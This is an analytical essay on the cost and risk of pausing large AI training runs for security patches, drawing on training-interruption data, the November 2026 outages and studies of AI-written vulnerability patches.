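Meta's largest training run of 2024, for Llama 3, stopped more than eight times a day and still produced a leading model. This suggests that stopping thousands of GPUs for a security patch may be practical, even partway through a run that lasts months.

Meta trained a Llama 3 language model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the run, in which the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The other 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or because operators changed the configuration or the training data. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled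 the other stops.

The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. If that share holds for the 54 days, Meta lost at most 130 hours, which gives an upper limit for the average stop:

130 / 466 ≈ 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes

Maintenance, including Linux kernel and firmware upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day. The 47 planned stops are slightly too few to account for this, but 32 of the unexpected stops were for unplanned server maintenance, which brings the total to 79. The paper doesn't report how many of these stops were used to install security patches.

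Meta changed kernels and firmware in the middle of a frontier training run, so such a run can be interrupted for security. However, each stop probably involved few servers. Meta was using maintenance trains, which update one group of servers at a time. The job used at most two-thirds of the cluster's about 24,000 GPUs, so servers that were already up to date could replace those due for an update. A job that fills its whole cluster has to wait while the update installs, so it would lose more than 17 minutes.

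### The parts of a stop

The cost of a full stop is

lost GPU-hours = GPUs × (work since the last checkpoint + halting + updating + restarting + checking)

with everything in the brackets in hours.

The company Lablup measured some of these parts in late 2025 while training a model with 102 billion parameters on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the job saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of the run, and each save took around 18 seconds. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work. When operators ended a run themselves shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only 3 to 6 minutes. Operators can choose when to stop for a patch, so they can avoid almost all of this lost work.

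Halting is also quick when one job has the cluster to itself, but it can take much longer on a shared system. On Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, one server took 23 hours to drain and reboot after a GPU error (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). Much of that time was probably spent waiting for other people's jobs to finish.

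The update itself takes one to two hours for firmware and often less than 30 minutes for a kernel, going by the figures from Meta's fleet. Reloading the checkpoint and training data took Lablup's cluster 33 minutes on average. A slow firmware update with a short check at the end would then take

0.1 (saving and halting) + 2 (updating) + 0.55 (reloading) + 0.35 (checking) = 3 hours

A longer acceptance test, such as the one that took up to 2.5 hours on the clusters that trained the Beam model, would bring the total above five hours.

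Restarting is the least predictable part. The 405-billion-parameter job ran on 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. If every server has a 99.9% chance of rebooting properly, the chance that all of them return is only

0.999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 13%

The operator should expect to replace about two. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe "warm standbys", extra servers already assigned to the job, which can take over from failed ones without a new round of server selection. Some faults appear only after the job has started. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on new AI chips at Microsoft, reports that many jobs failed within their first 5 to 20 minutes, often while loading data or a checkpoint.

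Lablup's operators also had trouble with restarts. Only four of the 12 series of automatic retries they observed got training running again. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. These jobs had stopped because something was wrong, so a planned restart of healthy servers should go better, but an operator who promises to resume training within three hours is taking a risk.

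When all the GPUs in the Llama 3 job stopped or started together, the data centre's power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once, which strained the grid. Operators of large clusters may therefore have to shut down and restart in steps.

### The price of compute and the price of time

The table compares a three-hour stop with a full-day stop, which an operator might want for thorough checks after an update. GPU prices vary by chip and contract, so the last column assumes $3 per GPU-hour.

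| Length of stop | Share of 54 days | Loss on 16,384 GPUs | Loss on 100,000 GPUs | Cost for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.23% | 49,152 GPU-hours | 300,000 GPU-hours | $0.9 million |
| 24 hours | 1.85% | 393,216 GPU-hours | 2.4 million GPU-hours | $7.2 million |

At the same price, 54 days on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $389 million. Even a full day is a small part of that.

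Stopping for three hours to patch each of the nine kernel flaws on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's list would have taken 27 hours, or 1.6% of those ten weeks. A full day of checks after each update would have raised the total to 243 hours, or 14.5%. Whether a developer can patch during a run without losing too much training time therefore depends much more on how long it spends checking than on how long the update takes.

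A developer can make up for some of the lost time by spending more on GPUs. One that has 100,000 GPUs and expects to lose one day out of 54 could still finish on schedule by adding about 1,900 more, if it had them from the start and training sped up in proportion.

Otherwise, the model arrives later, and in a race the delay could matter more than the bill. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One day is about 1% of a three-month lead, and three hours is just over 0.1%, so a single stop would hardly change who is ahead. But a rival that could provoke a three-hour stop every day would slow the run by an eighth, or almost a week over 54 days.

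The developer also has to consider what it would lose by leaving the flaw open. Suppose an attacker could use the flaw to corrupt the run, and the developer would notice only after 20 days and have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack. It would lose 480 hours, as much as 160 three-hour stops. On time alone, stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above

3 / 480 ≈ 0.6%

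If the stop needed another day of checks, the chance would have to be above 5.6%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but 0.6% is a low bar for a published flaw in a cluster that a state wants to sabotage. The bar would be higher if the developer could switch off the vulnerable component while training continued.

### Newer and larger clusters

The Llama 3 figures are more than two years old, and developers have since reduced the time they lose to failures.

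| Study | GPUs | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 97% |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| The same paper, ordinary restarts | about 100,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| The same paper, restarting one replica | about 100,000 | 80% (calculated) |

The second row comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run and a one-month run on the same cluster. Neither run lost more than 50 minutes of training at a time.

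ByteDance's engineers also deliberately stopped these runs to change code or data, 20 times in the three-month run and 31 times, or about once a day, in the one-month run. The changes were largely meant to speed up training, and by the end the two runs were 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast as at the start. If a company can stop a run about once a day to make it faster, it is hard to argue that it can't stop one for a security patch.

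ByteDance halts training immediately for urgent code changes and applies others at the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, a code update that kept the existing software environment let the job resume in 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for a full restart through the scheduler. This helps with flaws in the training code but doesn't update the kernel or firmware. An operator could still install a less urgent kernel patch at the next failure, when all the GPUs are already idle, and lose only the extra time the patch takes.

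At around 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day. That is roughly as many as the Llama 3 job had with half as many GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, however, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, and an ordinary restart takes 10 of them:

(18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

This is partly because the GPUs must reconnect to one another after each failure. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

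Meta's replica design recovers much of this time. In a test with 12 replicas, the whole job stopped for three minutes per failure and then ran on 11 replicas for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 80% comes from one short test in which engineers shut down a replica on purpose, so a long run might do better or worse. Meta has since found ways to cut the three-minute stop by about half.

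On a cluster this size, a three-hour stop loses as much time as 18 ordinary restarts, and Meta would expect 18 failures in under five and a half hours. A developer that accepts losing that much time to faulty hardware could surely accept an occasional stop for security.

Other designs try to avoid the restart altogether. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same portions of training data to several groups of GPUs, so that when a server fails, the other groups can supply the results. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40–50% compared with simply duplicating the work. But it requires two to three times as much computation, far more than a three-hour stop wastes. No developer would adopt it for security patches alone, though one that already used it to handle failures might be able to take servers out for patching too.

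Microsoft has also made large progress on unfamiliar hardware. At first, a job on more than 1,440 of its new accelerators typically ran for only 2.67 hours before failing. The company cut the average recovery time from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes, and by July 2025 a job on 2,048 accelerators had run for more than 79 hours without interruption.

### Errors that nobody notices

A job that restarts normally after an update may still run more slowly or compute wrong numbers. This risk is a better reason for caution about updating than the training time lost to the stop.

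Maintenance can slow a run without causing a failure. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had removed the setting that locked the GPUs' clock frequency. Small slowdowns are especially hard to notice. The speed of the Llama 3 job varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs got hotter around noon, so a 1% slowdown from a new driver could easily be mistaken for the effect of heat. Over 54 days, the run would lose 13 hours to that slowdown, more than it would lose to four three-hour stops.

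Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, is even harder to find. It caused six of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 record. On Meta's later cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 stops. Engineers traced these to seven servers after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. In its own clusters, ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults.

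Software can cause similar errors. Microsoft found several bugs in the software supplied for its new accelerators, including one that miscalculated the adjustments to a model's parameters. It lost less than an hour of training to this bug but took four days to diagnose it.

These errors involved faulty hardware, immature software or a diagnostic tool, and none came from a security patch. But a GPU driver patch changes software that the calculations depend on, so it could introduce the same kind of error, and the developer might discover it only after weeks of training with incorrect calculations.

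A short test may also miss the problem. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Samsung SDS that ran well for about five hours on 16 GPUs and then hung for three hours, seven steps before the end. The hang occurred because the training data was divided unevenly, which mattered only when one GPU ran out, so no short trial could have exposed it. During the hang, GPU utilisation still read 100%, but power consumption fell from around 1,000 watts per GPU to 190. An operator restarting after a patch should probably watch power as well as utilisation.

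To check their own changes, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few training steps after a deliberate restart, repeat them, and confirm that the loss, the measure of the model's error, is exactly the same as before. A step took about 20 seconds in Meta's large jobs, so repeating 30 of them would take only about ten minutes. This would catch an error that affects every calculation but could miss one that appears once a day. It can also wrongly flag a correct patch that changes the order of additions, because computers round their results and a different order can give slightly different totals.

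Meta looks for rarer errors by running identical training steps on individual servers and comparing the checkpoints they produce. The comparison works only with some optimisations switched off, so the tested software differs slightly from the software used in the real job.

These longer tests do not have to hold up the run. The developer could keep the last checkpoint from before the update, resume training after a short check, and run the long tests on spare servers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update corrupts the numbers, and the tests would reveal it within a day. The expected loss is

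0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours

compared with a certain loss of 24 hours if everyone waits for the tests. Waiting makes sense only if an error is likely, or if the developer doubts that its tests would find one. In that second case a day of waiting wouldn't help much either.

### Repairing before the run starts

A developer can avoid some interruptions by doing security work before training begins. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei had already called for slower AI development in a September essay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

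The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Amodei does not mention a backlog of unpatched flaws, and protecting weights from theft differs from protecting a run from sabotage, although better patching would help with both.

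Six weeks is as long as 336 three-hour stops, so Anthropic is evidently willing to accept a delay much longer than any single patch would require. The time before a run is also a good time for difficult repairs. No job is paused during the repairs, so engineers can update firmware, drivers, kernels and storage software together, then test the combination for days. If the combination gives wrong numbers, there is no half-trained model to damage.

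Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later in the group's model, and considers this a slight underestimate. The main reason for the difference is probably that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later run can use what its researchers learn.

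By that estimate, 42 days without pretraining delay progress by 5–7% of that time. If the same proportion held for shorter stops, a one-day stop would set the developer back by less than two hours. That is a large assumption, since a stop halfway through a run also leaves researchers waiting for a model they expected to use. Still, the estimate suggests that counting idle days overstates how far a developer falls behind its competitors.

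Security work before the run cannot remove flaws that nobody has found yet. If serious kernel flaws kept appearing at the rate of spring 2026, about seven new ones would appear during a 54-day run starting in January.

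## The November 2026 outages and the risk of hurried changes

Seven serious flaws in 54 days would mean a new patch about once a week, with little time to test each one. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large American organisations had serious outages, and many people suspected at the time that this kind of hurry was the cause. None involved a training cluster, but the outages show which failures testing can protect against and which it tends to miss.

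### What failed

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services, for almost 24 hours | A Windows defect that froze servers under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The air traffic network; no flights could depart for over four hours | A flood of data after the installation of a new router |
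| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments | A software bug in hardware on its own premises |
| 17 November | NSA | Its classified internal network, for three days | Patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the published explanations for these outages and four others from the same days. The NSA outage was the only one with explicit reports that someone had been patching security flaws. The review dates from 18 November, and later findings about Microsoft and the FAA have not changed that.

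Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) traces Microsoft's outage to a Windows fix made only for the company's gateway servers, which connect users to their email. Microsoft installed the fix in July, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. Under heavy load, however, it could freeze newer servers with many processor cores, and Microsoft's lab had tested it on machines with fewer cores and different traffic. A Microsoft executive attributed the freeze to "lock contention" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*), in which cores have to wait for one another to use something that only one can use at a time. More cores can mean a longer queue, which probably explains why the lab missed the problem.

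When servers froze, an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled all three. It is unclear whether the July fix was related to security.

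The FAA's trouble started with work on its network. The agency traced the flood of data to two places, one of them a radio site in Arkansas where its contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. On 30 November the contractor blamed two types of router that could not work together, and said that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker had earlier said that the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the new router had been connected to a flawed fibre line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). These accounts differ on who was at fault, but none of them involves a security patch.

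The FAA is also waiting for a vendor. It has mitigated the problem on more than 60 other routers by switching off the function that caused the flood, and L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change.

The NSA's case is the closest to a hurried security patch. On 21 October, US agencies told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). The NSA (2026) also published its own recommendation to install the patches. About four weeks later, its internal network broke down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

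Even here, the haste is an inference. The NSA has not said when it installed the patches that caused trouble or how long it tested them, and four weeks is enough time for a careful rollout. A bad patch is also not always the reason a system fails to restart, since restarting can expose an older problem, such as a setting that someone changed months ago and never tested.

### Haste or coincidence

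Some officials and executives blamed the outages on the push to fix security flaws. Senator Mark Warner pointed to a race to patch flaws that AI tools find faster than companies can repair. Hochstein notes reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA told Congress the outages were related to such repairs.

Hurried patching is a plausible cause of the outages, because so many changes in such a short time would surely cause some failures. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It quotes Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of a security company, who says that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. They also tend to change kernels and network components, on which everything else depends.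 According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

But Clayton's statement to Congress was more limited. It described the outages as separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That fits at least four of the five cases, since Microsoft, the FAA, the NSA and Apple had all changed something, but it doesn't show that they made the changes in a hurry or to fix a security flaw. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' security patches sometimes caused short-term disruption, but he too described the outages as distinct, with different causes. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained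 anything.

Mark Giles, whose company runs the outage tracker Downdetector, considers the timing mostly a coincidence. Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US complaints in a day. According to *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026), large outages happen a little more than once a week on average, and the week in question had four. If they were independent and occurred 1.1 times a week, chance alone would produce a week with four or more once or twice a year. Christmas week and a week in June had even more, so the past year had at least three such weeks, not far from what chance predicts.

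Coincidence can explain why the outages happened close together, but not what caused each one. Chase's bug or Apple's update could still turn out to have come with a security patch. The published evidence supports the familiar point that changing a running system can break it, and it includes one clear case in which the change was a security patch.

Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's British and American data have fallen since about 2022, even though the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If patches often caused major failures, Downdetector would probably have recorded more of them this year. However, it relies on complaints from the public, so it would miss a failure on a classified network or a stalled training run.

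### How long to test a patch

A longer test finds more faulty patches, but the flaw stays open while the test runs. An operator who wants to lose as little training time as possible can compare the two risks:

expected loss = (chance of a faulty patch × share of faults the test misses × loss from a faulty patch) + (daily chance of an attack × days of testing × loss from an attack)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 4% of kernel patches are faulty, and that installing a faulty one on the whole cluster sets training back 50 hours. An attack through the security flaw sets training back 480 hours, because the developer has to return to a checkpoint from 20 days earlier. A four-hour test catches half of the faulty patches, a one-day test catches 70%, and a one-week test catches 90%.

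The table gives the expected loss for two flaws. One is obscure and hard to reach, with a 0.02% chance of attack each day. The other has a public exploit and a 2% chance of attack each day.

| Length of test | Expected loss, obscure flaw | Expected loss, public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 4 hours | 1.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 day | 0.7 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 1 week | 0.9 hours | 67.4 hours |

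For example, testing the patch for the obscure flaw for one day gives

0.04 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.0002 × 1 × 480 ≈ 0.7 hours

A day of testing is best for the obscure flaw, and a week is only slightly worse. When an exploit is public, the operator should install the patch at once, because even the four-hour test loses more time to exposure (1.6 hours) than it saves by catching faulty patches (1 hour).

Most flaws are probably closer to the obscure one. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told Reuters (in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg) that about 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. The PHP flaws were among the exceptions. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had reported millions of attempts to exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). A frontier developer can't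 rely too heavily on this low rate, because a state that wants to sabotage a particular cluster may use flaws that nobody has seen in an attack.

If a mitigation such as blocking the vulnerable component stops 99% of attacks, the daily chance of a successful attack falls from 2% to 0.02%, which is low enough to justify a day of testing. Together AI took roughly this approach to Copy Fail, removing the component first and testing new kernels afterwards.

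The answer also depends on how often patches fail, which probably varies a great deal between, say, a small kernel fix and a new GPU driver. With the other figures unchanged, the four-hour test is worthwhile despite the public exploit if more than 6.4% of patches are faulty:

1.6 / (0.5 × 50) = 6.4%

An operator can estimate this rate by recording how many of its patches it had to withdraw, but it needs a fairly long record. After 50 patches without a fault, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 6%, which is barely enough to justify skipping the test.

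A patch that silently corrupts the calculations could waste far more than 50 hours. If it wasted 480 hours, as an attack would, the expected loss would be 19.2 hours if the patch were installed untested and 11.2 hours with the four-hour test. The four-hour test would then be the best choice even with a public exploit, assuming it also caught half of these errors, which is optimistic.

Tests for stability also don't show whether a patch removes the flaw. NVIDIA's incomplete container toolkit patch of September 2024 could have run for months without causing instability. An operator with a working demonstration of the flaw should run it on a patched server and also try some variations of the attack.

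### Trying the patch on a few servers

The usual compromise is to try a patch on a few machines first, as Meta does in its phased rollouts. Because those machines do real work, the trial can reveal faults that a lab would miss, and a bad patch harms only a small part of the system. But in a training cluster, the trial can easily be too small.

Suppose that a new driver crashes one server in a thousand each day. The chance that a one-day trial on 20 servers reveals the problem is

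1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

On the full cluster of 4,000 servers, the same driver would cause about four crashes a day, and each would stop a synchronised job. The operator would need to test the driver on about 2,300 servers to have a 90% chance of seeing a crash within a day. A web company could tolerate this driver, since other servers would take over the work of the few that crashed.

Other faults do not appear on a few servers however long the trial lasts, because they depend on how thousands of servers work together. The network card settings that slowed Meta's job on 8,000 GPUs caused no trouble in smaller jobs. Microsoft's July fix ran on its real gateway servers for more than three months, in effect a long trial, and then failed when the load rose high enough. Load on a training cluster also peaks, for example when every server reads the last checkpoint from shared storage after a restart.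 A trial on 20 servers would put little strain on that storage.

Trial machines should also resemble the rest of the cluster. Microsoft's lab had the wrong kind of server, and a trial on a training cluster can have the same problem if the cluster contains several generations of network cards or firmware. The operator should include each combination in the trial, which may take more servers than it would like to spare.

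A small trial can harm machines outside the trial. The FAA's problems spread from a handful of sites to 17 of its 22 main control centres for flights between airports. For a trial in a training cluster to be realistic, the trial server has to share a network and storage with the other servers, so a bad driver on it could disturb them too. Isolating the server would prevent this, but the trial would then miss most faults in how servers communicate.

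The only realistic way to test for such faults may be to resume the training run on the whole cluster, keeping the checkpoint from before the update in case the patch fails. If the patch works, almost nothing is lost except the time the run was stopped. The FAA had no such fallback, because it could not reverse thousands of flight cancellations.

This makes installing patches promptly less risky for a training run than for a bank or an air traffic network, as long as the operator can restore the old software quickly. If a faulty patch delayed the run by 5 hours instead of 50, the expected loss from installing it untested would fall from 2 hours to 0.2. Kernels are easy to restore because a server can keep the old version on disk and boot it again. Firmware is riskier because a failed update can leave a component unusable.

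The old version has to remain usable for a long time. Office Watch reports that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help in November because the change was months old. Engineers had to roll out a new fix that restored the earlier code. On a training cluster, a driver installed in the first week of a run could fail in the tenth, after newer kernels and storage software came to depend on it. Engineers would then have to undo several changes together, and some might be security patches.

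## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and automated repair

AI could also repair flaws. A system that can find a flaw in a network driver can already analyze much of the driver's code, so it may be able to write a patch, test it, install it, and undo the change if something breaks. An operator could run thousands of copies at once, day and night. On this view, discovery improved first, and repair will soon catch up.

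DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest in automated repair, from 2023 to 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help.

### The 2025 final

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as curl and the Linux service manager systemd. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most were new variants of historical flaws, so AI models could not simply recall the original patches. Seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

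Most systems searched for flaws with both fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it, and language models, which read the code and designed inputs to reach suspicious parts. To write a patch, a system usually traced the crash to its cause, changed the code and rebuilt the program. It then reran the crashing input, ran the project's own tests, and tried again if anything failed.

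Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for a crashing input, and both awards fell by up to half as the deadline approached. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams and checked patches by hand afterwards. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, and Theori, the company that later found Copy Fail, missed second place because of these penalties. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won.

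The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. Some older accounts give 77% found and 61% patched because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

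Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the widely quoted $152 is the average cost of any successful task, which could be a patch, a crashing input or a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,350 for each of the 43 flaws patched. That includes the cost of searching and of several teams working on the same flaw, but it is still far less than the cost of stopping 100,000 GPUs for three hours, which is about $900,000.

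In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 22 planted flaws (37% of the total) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The share of flaws found more than doubled in a year, while the share of found flaws that teams patched rose only from 68% to 80%. The comparison is rough, partly because the semifinal accepted a patch only from a team that had triggered the flaw itself.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of the Linux kernel and most drivers and firmware. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws found and 12 patched.

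The contest was easier than repairing a cluster in other ways. In a later test, a basic AI coding agent correctly patched about half of the planted flaws. During the contest, no vendor had to approve or release a patch, and no server had to restart.

### Repair tools since the contest

Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security patches, in October 2025. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about three a week, according to The Hacker News (2025). Human researchers reviewed every patch before it was submitted (Google DeepMind, 2025).

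In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, so that maintainers can receive a patch with each eligible bug report. This covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Google engineers still review the patches during the trial period (Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*). Companies can also use CodeMender on their own code, but their developers must approve each change (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*).

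OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports far larger figures. By June 2026, the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI does not explain how the software makes this classification, and some findings may have disappeared because developers rewrote the code for other reasons. A finding can also be much less serious than the flaws in Anthropic's ledger.

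Despite these numbers, OpenAI calls patching the new bottleneck. It pays outside experts to check AI-written reports and patches before maintainers see them. Their first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. In a pilot for six projects, GitHub and Microsoft also checked AI findings before reporting them, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic's tool for companies' own code has led to thousands of patches, but users decide which to apply.

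### How often AI-written patches are correct

The patches still need human review because they are not yet reliable, although the results depend heavily on which flaws the researchers choose.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and altered the surrounding code so that models could not copy the original patch. The best of 11 AI agents stopped the known attack in 97% of cases but properly repaired only 59% of the flaws. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Increasing the budget from $5 to $25 per task raised the best agent's score to only 61.5%, so spending more on the same model is unlikely to solve the problem.

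The results were worse for six complicated flaws from 2026, including Copy Fail, whose proper patches involved several files or functions. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 6,080 patches by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as follows:

- 26.0% removed the flaw and did no harm.
- 20.1% removed it but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
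- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

When the models were given correct advice about the cause and the repair, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with 15% when the advice was wrong. These rates may be too low, since critics told 1Password that its limits on cost and tools had reduced the models' performance. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models also did most of the grading.

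The best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 easier flaws from the 2025 final, or 71%, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so failure rates have probably fallen.

Writing the patches costs very little. In 1Password's test, an attempt with automatic checks cost $2.81 with the more expensive model. One such attempt at each of the roughly 4,460 reported flaws without a patch in Anthropic's November count would cost about $12,500. If an expert needed two hours to review each patch, the reviews would take about 8,920 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Many of the patches would fail review and need another attempt.

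### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

A working exploit proves itself. If an input gives an attacker control of a program, anyone can run it and see the result. A patch has to meet a much wider standard:

- **Exploit:** there is at least one input that makes the program do something forbidden.
- **Patch:** no input makes the new program do anything forbidden, and every legitimate input still gives the intended result.

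Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose that one random input in a billion still triggers the flaw after a patch. Ten million random tests would miss it with a probability of

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000 ≈ 99%

An attacker who can read the code doesn't have to search at random.

Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a program that runs Ruby code. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby should bundle them into a list, but a wrong number in one condition sometimes left 15 arguments unbundled. Another part of mruby, which needed a list, then treated an ordinary value as a memory address and crashed. An AI agent added a check just before the crash, which stopped the known attack but left the faulty condition unchanged. Other parts of mruby read arguments in the same way, and a similar input still triggered the flaw through one of them.

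A patch can also remove a flaw but break something else. In PHP, the call range(9.9, []) could cause a crash. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a patch that rejects the call unless both values are text. The patch stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept.

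Zhang and colleagues measured how often such mistakes get through. They had Claude Code and a simpler agent patch the contest's flaws. Among patches that had passed every automatic test, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's, compared with 16–21% for two of the best contest systems. The more accurate systems generally tried several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model review the patch.

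Better tests help, but they still miss some incomplete patches. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each unpatched program to produce many test inputs, ran them on both the patched version and a carefully repaired one, and compared the results. Even so, 7.1% of the best agent's accepted patches left part of the cause in place. This method also needs a correct version to compare with, which nobody has during a real repair. A mathematical proof could cover every input, but it would require an exact statement of what the program should do, which most software lacks.

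People make these mistakes too, as NVIDIA's incomplete container toolkit patch showed. Shen and colleagues had to discard some tasks because the developers' own patches had not removed the cause. An AI-written patch therefore doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, but the studies don't measure how often human experts would fail to fix the same flaws.

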